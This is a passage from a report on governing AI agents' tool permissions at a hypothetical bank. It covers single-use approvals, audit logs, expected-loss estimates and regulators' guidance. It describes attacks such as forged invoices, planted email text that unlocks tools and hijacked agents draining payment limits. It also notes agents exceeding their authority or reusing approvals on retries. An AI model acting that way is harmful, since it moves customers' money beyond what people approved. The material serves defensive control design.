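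Hiding a tool also doesn't limit how the agent uses it once it appears. Iyer and Babu state that their method doesn't stop bad arguments to an authorised tool, so the payment to Mallory would go through. The method also fails completely if an attacker's text can set the condition for showing the tool, for example if an email containing the words "payment confirmed" counts as confirmation.

Aldmoor can combine the two approaches. Its software could hide the release tool from the agent until the bank's records contain a checker's approval, and then compare the recipient and amount in the agent's call with those in the approval. An agent that met an error before the approval was recorded would have no release tool to call.

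### Approvals that work once

An approval should cover one exact payment, because software can't check payment details against a general approval such as "OK to pay the supplier". When the checker approves the supplier's invoice, software can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the account number, amount, currency or invoice number changes. It computes the code again just before releasing the payment and refuses the payment if the two codes differ.

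The approval should also expire, because the checker relied on what the bank knew that day. By the end of the week the supplier may have reported that someone broke into its email.

Making an approval work only once is harder. Suppose the agent sends the $48,000 and the payment system doesn't reply. The payment may or may not have gone through. Agents often retry automatically after an error, and they can run several calls at the same time. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) points out that both behaviors undermine the assumption that an agent will use a payment mandate exactly once.

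Many systems rely on a single-use token, a code that software issues after an approval and cancels after one call. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) explains how this can fail. When the agent retries a payment, the old token no longer works, but the software finds a valid approval and issues a new token. The supplier then receives two payments totaling $96,000, although each token worked only once.

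Aldmoor should therefore count uses of the approval, not of the token, and keep the count where restarting the agent can't reset it. ToolFence's software handles this well by reserving the single use before it sends the call. The use is gone if the payment succeeds, and becomes available again if the payment system confirms that nothing happened. If the result is unknown, the reservation stays in place until someone finds out.

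A payment system can also recognise duplicates if every attempt at a payment carries the same reference number. This prevents a second payment, but the bank may still not know what happened to the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that withdrawing an agent's permission likewise blocks the retry but doesn't show whether the original request went through. Aldmoor has to look up the payment before it tells the supplier anything.

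*Permission to Retry* (2026) sets a stricter condition for retrying a request. The agent's authority must still be valid at the time of the retry, and the bank needs either working protection against duplicates or proof that the earlier attempt is closed. If the approval expires while nobody knows where the $48,000 is, the agent can't retry, and an employee has to resolve the payment. This is inconvenient, but a late payment is much easier to correct than a double one. The study tests its rules on a single artificial refund with scripted approvals, so it doesn't measure how often agents reuse approvals in practice.

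### When a read-only agent influences a payment

Suppose Aldmoor uses one agent to read invoices and another to pay them, and the reading agent has no payment tools. A forged invoice arrives with a thief's account number. The reading agent copies the number into its summary, and the payment agent sends the money there. The summary determined where the money went, even though the reading agent changed no records.

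Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to prevent it. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and database, follows information as it passes between them, and applies fixed rules to the whole path. Aldmoor could use such a rule to hold any payment whose account number came from an outside document. SEAgent stopped every attack in Ji and colleagues' tests, but the researchers assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to. ToolPrivBench shows that agents also exceed it after an ordinary error, so Aldmoor would still need to limit each agent's own tools.

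Labels help only if they stay attached to the information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' memory systems, which merge old notes into shorter ones. In 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged notes kept a claim but lost the restrictions on how an agent could use it. For example, "account number from an unchecked invoice" could become "the supplier's account number".

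Aldmoor's safest fix is to have its software take the account number from the supplier record, which neither agent can edit, and ignore any number in a message. The same applies to claims of authority. If the reading agent writes that a checker has approved the payment, the release software should treat this as ordinary text and check for the approval independently.

Agents can exceed a limit together even if none of them passes on false information, as the copies of the refund agent could. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example in which an agent with permission to buy one item hands the task to another agent, and each buys one. Both purchases should count against the same approval.

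An agent's tool list therefore doesn't fully describe its power. If someone connects a summarising agent to the payment agent, the summarising agent gains influence over payments even though its own tools stay the same. The bank should review that connection as it would a new tool.

### What the log should record

A simple log of tool calls would show that the agent paid $48,000, but not where the account number came from or which approval the software used. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording these with each action:

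- the tool and its arguments
- the source of each input, and how far the bank trusts it
- the permission and the approval that the software relied on
- how many times the agent had already used that approval
- the time, and the result of every check.

Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who deletes or edits an entry breaks the chain.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their log on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as the agent returning to an earlier point in its work and reusing an old approval. A log of tool calls alone revealed 17% of the faults, while the full log revealed 98%, and neither produced a false alarm. But the researchers designed both the faults and the log, so a bank should expect to miss a larger share of its own failures, especially kinds that nobody has thought of. Recording an action in the full log took about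 22 microseconds and less than a kilobyte of storage.

The log can't record actions that bypass the software, and Shah and Kathrotia don't claim to protect it from an operator who can rewrite the whole store. Aldmoor should give control of the log to a team that doesn't run the agents. The bank should also restrict who can read the log, since the entries will contain customers' data and may reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

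The log should also record refused calls. If the software blocks 40 attempts to pay the same unknown account, no money moves, so the attempts don't appear in the bank's accounts, and the log may be the only sign that someone is attacking the agent.

### What enforcement cannot judge

Software can verify that the right agent sent the approved amount to the approved account only once, but not that the payment should have been made. If a real supplier bills Aldmoor $48,000 for work it never did, and the checker approves the invoice, the payment passes all six steps. Better rules, such as requiring a delivery record, can catch some of these cases, but only the ones someone has anticipated.

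Alert closures are harder to control than payments. Software can compare a payment's account number and amount with what a person approved, but a closure has only an alert number, an outcome and a reason. Software can limit the agent to one type of alert, or refuse a closure if the agent hasn't looked at a linked account. It can't check whether the outcome is right, because the bank has no known answer to compare it with.

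Suppose the triage agent had authority to close the bakery's alert. It would use a permitted tool on the right customer, and every statement in the reason it gave would be true. The policy check would allow the closure unless Aldmoor had already written a rule about linked accounts.

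## Justifying each tool grant

Software outside the model can restrict an agent to the tools it has been granted, but it can't determine whether granting them was a good idea. Aldmoor has to decide that before the agent makes its first tool call, and the bank needs to record its reasons.

### Four conditions

Aldmoor can justify a grant if it meets four conditions:

- The agent's task needs the tool.
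- No weaker tool would do.
- The bank has stated the risk that remains after its controls.
- A named person has accepted that risk.

The second condition rules out the most tools. Almost any tool saves time compared with having no agent, so Aldmoor should compare each tool with the next less powerful option. An agent that could close alerts only after an analyst confirmed each one would save no time over an agent that recommends, because the analyst does the same work in both cases. It would also add a risk, because a faulty approval gate could let it close alerts without confirmation.

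Some banks deliberately give their agents only the weaker tool. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the Singapore agency that regulates media and promotes digital technology, describes a system at the private banking arm of OCBC, a large Singapore bank. The system's agents read clients' tax filings and company reports, then draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. They run only when a predefined workflow starts them, and they can't decide whether to accept a client. A person checks and approves the memo.

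For the third condition, a statement of risk has to be specific enough for someone to accept or refuse, such as "at most $20,000 in 30 days, and the bank bears it" rather than "low risk." IMDA points out that some risk always remains after a firm has chosen a suitable task and limited the agent, so the firm has to judge whether it can tolerate what remains.

The person who accepts the risk must be free to refuse it, so the manager whose budget gains from the staff savings is again the wrong choice.

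### What makes a grant risky

Five factors matter most:

- Size of harm: what one wrong call can cost, including the cost to customers and victims of crime.
- Reversibility: whether the bank can undo the call, and how quickly.
- Chance of detection: whether anyone would notice the mistake.
- Exposure to untrusted text: whether outsiders can write something the agent reads.
- Volume and speed: how many calls the agent makes, and how many it could make before someone stopped it.

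IMDA's list also includes the complexity of the task and whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent, since the firm may then see less of what the agent does.

Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, graded its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests alone, with audits afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

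The method is sensible, but one result is doubtful. Dayos put password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. The company can reset a password again, but it can't recover what an intruder read or sent in the meantime. A bank should ask what someone could do between a mistake and its correction, and by that test password resets belong near the top.

### Expected loss

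For ordinary mistakes, most of these factors fit into one formula:

Expected monthly loss = calls × error rate × share of errors not caught in time × loss per error

Suppose Aldmoor's agent releases 2,000 payments a month and gets two of them (0.1%) wrong, and each error that nobody catches in time costs $20,000.

- If the bank catches half of them, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $20,000 a month.
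- If it catches 95%, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $2,000 a month.

The second figure is an average. Aldmoor would lose nothing in most months and $20,000 about once every ten months.

The formula also helps the bank choose between rungs. Suppose a checker spends three minutes on each payment, or 100 hours a month, which costs $6,000 at $60 an hour. The bank catches 95% of errors with the checker and 50% with software alone.

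| Loss per error | Agent stages, checker releases | Agent releases alone |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 in losses + $6,000 in staff time = $8,000 | $20,000 |
| $900 | $90 in losses + $6,000 in staff time = $6,090 | $900 |

The checker is worth paying for on the large payments but not on the small ones, even though the agent is equally accurate on both. Multiplying the full error rate by the staff time saved would not show this, because removing the checker also changes the share of errors the bank catches.

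How long the bank has to catch an error depends on the type of payment. It may have months to correct a mistaken card refund, but it has to catch a mistaken instant payment before sending it.

Dollars are a poor measure of the harm from wrong closures and holds, because most of it falls on other people. If analysts catch half of the agent's ten wrong closures a month, Aldmoor should record the expected harm as five missed customers a month, even if it never pays anything for them. For holds, it should record the number of innocent customers who lose access to their money.

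### Why an attack needs a cap

Every term in the formula is an average over normal work, and an attacker can change all of them at once. A hijacked agent makes more calls than usual, and every call is wrong. The attacker designs the payments to pass the bank's checks and chooses the largest amounts available. Past error rates don't predict this, because the attacker may not have tried yet.

If the average payment in the example is also $20,000, the agent handles $40 million a month. Without a limit, all of that money is at risk, which is 20,000 times the expected loss of $2,000.

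Each grant therefore needs a second figure, the most that a fully hijacked agent could do before software stopped it. For payments this is the cumulative limit, and for other tools it could be how many customer records the agent can read per case or how many accounts it can freeze in an hour. The person who accepts the risk should ask whether the bank could bear that loss tomorrow, however unlikely it seems.

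Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy systems, uses such a cap for its own payroll agent, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed permission that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. The cap is the sum of base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against it. A cap alone would still let an attacker redirect a whole month's pay. Terminal 3 reduces that risk by keeping employees' bank account numbers inside the hardware, so they never reach the agent.

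### Aldmoor's thirteen tools

The table shows the grants Aldmoor could start with. Release payment has two rows because card refunds and supplier payments carry different risks.

| Tool | Authority level | Reason | Main risk | Control | Evidence needed to widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer profile | Read | Triage needs the stated business and expected turnover | Revealing that a suspicious activity report exists | Access by case; past reports hidden from customer-facing agents | Old cases that needed another customer's profile |
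| Read transactions | Read | Triage compares activity with turnover | Missing a linked account | Access by case; software lists large accounts left unopened | Old cases, like the bakery's, in which a linked account changes the outcome |
| Check sanctions list | Read | Every alert needs a name check | Triggering an automatic freeze | A copy of the list with no link to live screening | None; no wider use planned |
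| Search outside news | Read, by a separate agent | Press reports can explain or deepen suspicion | Leaking names; planted text | One archive; results returned in fixed fields | Tests with attackers who adapt |
| Write case note | Recommend | Investigators need the agent's findings | A guess that later readers take as fact | "Unconfirmed" label; no overwriting | None; a person confirms each note |
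| Recommend outcome | Recommend | Analysts need a proposal to test | Analysts accepting wrong closures | Outcome left blank on screen; planted test cases | See "close alert" |
| Draft report | Stage | Writing takes investigators' time | Invented or missing facts | The reporting officer edits and files | None; filing stays with the officer |
| Prepare payment | Stage | Typing invoices is slow | Wrong account or duplicate | Account number taken from the supplier record; checker | See "release payment" |
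| Close alert | Not granted yet | Recommending is enough for now | The same scheme missed every month | Analysts close every alert | About 3,000 salary alerts re-examined, none suspicious |
| File report | Not granted | Drafting is enough | Naming innocent customers | No filing permission on the agent's login | None would be enough |
| Place hold | Act alone | Money can leave before a person can look | Innocent customers without money | New or changed payees only; two-hour limit; hourly cap | Share of holds that stopped theft, and the cost to everyone else |
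| Change payee details | Not granted | Staff can phone the supplier | Redirecting later payments | No write access to supplier records | None would be enough |
| Release payment: card refunds | Act alone | Checking small refunds costs more than it saves | A hijacked agent draining the limit | Original card only; cumulative limits | Clean refunds, plus attack tests |
| Release payment: suppliers | Act after approval | The agent can choose the best day to pay | Paying twice | One-use approval tied to account and amount | About 3,000 clean payments across many suppliers |

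Aldmoor gives its agent more freedom to place holds than to close alerts because a hold on an instant payment has to be placed immediately, whereas an alert can be closed the next morning.

The table covers one tool at a time, so the bank also has to record which agent holds which tools and check the combinations.

### How authority can grow

Banks already widen an employee's authority as the employee builds a track record. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) quotes Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, as asking, "Why would we grant an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager?" A manager's limits are a reasonable ceiling for an agent's, but an agent's record is weaker evidence in one respect, because a software update can replace the model overnight. Aldmoor can build the record in three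 stages.

In a historical replay, the agent works through old cases and the bank compares its answers with the right ones. This is fast and changes nothing in the live records, but the test fails if the agent can see information from after the alert. If the landscaping company's owner was arrested last year, a news search today will find the arrest. The customer profile may also contain the investigator's conclusion. Aldmoor therefore has to restore every record to its state on the day of the alert and switch off live searches. The right answers should come from re-examined cases, not from the original decisions.

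In parallel running, the agent handles live cases and records what it would have done, while staff decide without seeing its answer. This tests the agent on current customers and real system errors. When the agent and staff disagree, a third person has to find out who was right. Parallel running does little to test how the agent responds to attacks, because nobody gains by deceiving an agent whose answers have no effect.

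In a limited release, the agent takes real actions on a small share of the work. IMDA suggests limiting an early release to certain users, tools or systems. In October 2025 GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave coding agents only to its own employees, who could use them only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks before extending access to other agencies. Aldmoor could let its agent issue card refunds the same way, with low limits and a person who checks every refund the next day.

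### How many clean cases are enough

If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a run with no errors, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This is the source of the earlier figures for salary alerts. 300 clean cases support a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. At 2,000 payments a month, Aldmoor needs six weeks to collect 3,000 cases.

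If the agent makes one error, Aldmoor can keep the results and extend the test. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so the bank needs roughly 4,750 cases in total. It must not discard the failed run and repeat the test until a run has no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing any one test of 3,000 cases, but a 40% chance of passing at least one test in ten.

The rule also shows when more testing is the wrong choice. In the payment example, the bank could cut its expected loss from $20,000 to $2,000 by showing that the error rate was 0.01% instead of 0.1%. That would take 30,000 payments without an error, or 15 months. Raising the share of errors caught from 50% to 95% would reduce the loss by the same amount and is probably quicker.

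Three problems can make a clean run look better than it is:

- The cases may not be independent. If 3,000 payments went to 60 suppliers who each send the same form every time, the bank has tested the agent on something closer to 60 cases, and the bound is about 5%.
- The checkers may miss errors. If they find only half, a clean run of 3,000 supports a bound of 0.2%.
- The run may contain too few hard cases. If one salary alert in 1,000 is suspicious, 3,000 of them contain about three. They can show that suspicious salary alerts are rare, but not that the agent would recognise one.

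The rule doesn't apply to attacks at all, because an attacker doesn't choose cases at random.

### What voids the evidence

The evidence applies only to the agent that the bank tested. A new model, prompt or tool makes a different agent, and a change in the customers or the data can matter as much.

IMDA recommends that firms define which changes trigger a review, and match the review to the risk. It treats a model update or a change in autonomy as material, and gives prompt refinements as an example of a minor change that may need only a light review. A light review of prompt changes seems inadequate for an agent that can move money. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, adding an instruction made Qwen3.5-397B much less likely to use an overly powerful tool. Deleting that instruction later would look like a minor change.

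Aldmoor doesn't have to repeat everything after each change. For a new prompt, it can rerun the historical cases before the edit goes live. A new model should also go through parallel running. For a new tool, the bank should first check what the agent could do by combining it with its existing tools. Each rerun needs some cases the developers haven't seen, or they may keep adjusting the prompt until it passes one familiar set.

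Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, the AI vendor's reply to the Financial Stability Board's June draft, argues for reassessment after such events instead of on fixed dates. A yearly review comes too late for a model that changes overnight and wastes effort on an agent that hasn't changed. Event-based reassessment works only if the bank knows about the change. GFMA asked the Board to encourage outside suppliers to disclose material model changes promptly. Aldmoor should go further in its own contracts and require the supplier to keep the tested version available until the bank has tested the next one.

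### When to withdraw a grant

Some reasons for withdrawal are obvious, such as a successful attack or more errors than the bank said it would accept. Others are easier to miss:

- The agent starts looking up customers its task doesn't require. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* gives access to unnecessary databases and customer records as a sign of scope creep or misuse.
- The log or the emergency stop has failed a test.
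- The person who accepted the risk has left and nobody has replaced them.
- The agent hasn't used the tool for three months, so the task probably doesn't need it.

Withdrawal usually means moving down a rung. If the refund agent loses its release tool, it can still prepare refunds for staff to send.

The bank also needs people who can take over the work if it withdraws the grant. If Aldmoor's agent closed 2,000 salary alerts a month and then lost that authority, analysts would have 667 more hours of work every month, enough for about four people. A bank that has cut those jobs will be reluctant to withdraw the grant, even when the evidence supports doing so. IMDA adds that staff can forget how to do a process by hand. Aldmoor should keep analysts working on some salary alerts, which also gives it new cases for comparison.

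### The grant record

A record for card refunds could look like this. It assumes 300 refunds a month with an average of $40.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and tool | Refund agent; release payment |
| Task | Return fees and duplicate charges to customers' cards |
| Limits | Original card and amount; $1,000 per payment, $5,000 in 24 hours, $20,000 in 30 days |
| Weaker tool considered | Prepare payment; rejected because checking would take 15 hours a month |
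| Evidence | 300 clean refunds in parallel running, so an error rate below about 1% |
| Expected loss | At most about $60 a month, if the bank catches half the errors |
| Worst case | $20,000 in 30 days, borne by the bank |
| Accepted by | The head of operational risk, by name, with the date |
| Void if | The model, prompt, tools or refund policy change |
| Withdraw if | More than three wrong refunds in a month, or any refund to another card |
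| Expires | After 12 months |

The expected loss is trivial, but the worst case, $20,000, is more than 300 times larger, and that is the main risk the person who signs the grant is accepting. The evidence is also much weaker than 3,000 clean cases would be, but at $40 a refund, a 1% error rate costs so little that more testing would cost more than it saved.

### What authorities ask firms to document

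No authority considered here asks for a record of this kind for every tool. IMDA's framework, which is voluntary and covers every industry, comes closest. Version 1.5, from May 2026, recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and that a central system keep track of all agents and their permissions. It also recommends that the firm record when a person delegates authority to an agent, and that the agent receive no more authority than that person has.

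The MAS guidelines carry more weight for a bank because they set out what the regulator expects. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. It applies to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, to all forms of AI, including agents. Firms need an inventory of their AI that includes approved uses and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. They also need risk assessments that consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it performed badly. Both have to be ready by October 2027, and the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control follow a year later. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk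 management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

An inventory of AI systems can still be too coarse. Aldmoor could list its triage agent as one entry, "supports alert review", and later add the closing tool without changing the entry. Certavixx proposes treating the whole system to which a firm delegates authority, including its tools and permissions, as the unit of governance. Attaching a grant record to each inventory entry would have much the same effect.

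In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, warns that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority the user intended. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report creates no new duties, but it gives a brokerage a fair idea of what an examiner may ask to see.

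The main US guidance on banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The banking regulators issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace their earlier guidance, in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and matching notices from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The guidance still applies to other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms. The regulators also withdrew their 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work.

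At a US bank, the statistical model that raises an alert can therefore fall under the guidance, while the agent that might close the alert falls outside it. Even for the model, the guidance is fairly soft. In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a mid-sized bank like Aldmoor may be smaller. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, only for poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

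A bank still has to do the paperwork despite the exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote that leaves the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The reporting and sanctions laws also apply whether a person or an agent closes the alert. When the regulators issued the guidance, they planned to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

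### Fixed prohibitions or case-by-case grading

The consultation on the Financial Stability Board's draft ran from 10 June to 22 July 2026 and drew more than 100 responses. Respondents disagreed about whether some powers should be off limits to all agents or whether each firm should grade every case, a question directly relevant to tool grants.

JPMorgan Chase asked the Board not to expect the same controls for every agent, because agents differ in what they can reach, how independently they act and how much harm they can do. GFMA took a similar position and argued that firms are best placed to decide which of their uses are material. Certavixx wants minimum requirements. In its view, strength in other areas can't make up for unrestricted access to customers' money, unlimited use of tools, a missing tamper-proof log or an untested emergency stop.

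Grading usually fits the facts better than a blanket rule. Certavixx itself notes that a bank could use one model to draft research summaries, recommend loans or execute payments, with very different risks each time. A blanket rule can also cause harm. A ban on agents that act alone on customers' accounts would stop Aldmoor's agent from holding a suspicious payment at 2 a.m.

Grading is open to bias because the firm does it and wants the savings. In the payment example, a manager who writes "95% of errors caught" instead of "50%" cuts the estimated expected loss by 90% without changing anything at the bank. It may take years to find out whether the figure was right. A prohibition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an estimate.

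JPMorgan Chase and Certavixx disagree less than they seem to. JPMorgan Chase accepts that a firm may prohibit some actions outright, and a bank that graded honestly would probably never approve any of the four things on Certavixx's list. They disagree mainly about whether regulators or firms should write the list. Both have something to gain, since large banks want flexibility and a vendor that promotes formal assurance may benefit if regulators demand more of it.

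A bank can use both methods without waiting for regulators to settle this. Prohibitions suit powers where an attacker could choose when to use them, the harm is hard to undo and a weaker tool does the job. On that basis, no Aldmoor agent should change payee details, raise its own limits, lift a hold, edit its own log or file a suspicious activity report. The bank can grade everything else. It may want to revisit the list as agents improve, as Dayos plans to do with the requests its agent isn't allowed to handle. But only the board should be able to remove an item, after reviewing the evidence. A new estimate from the manager who wants the tool should not be enough.
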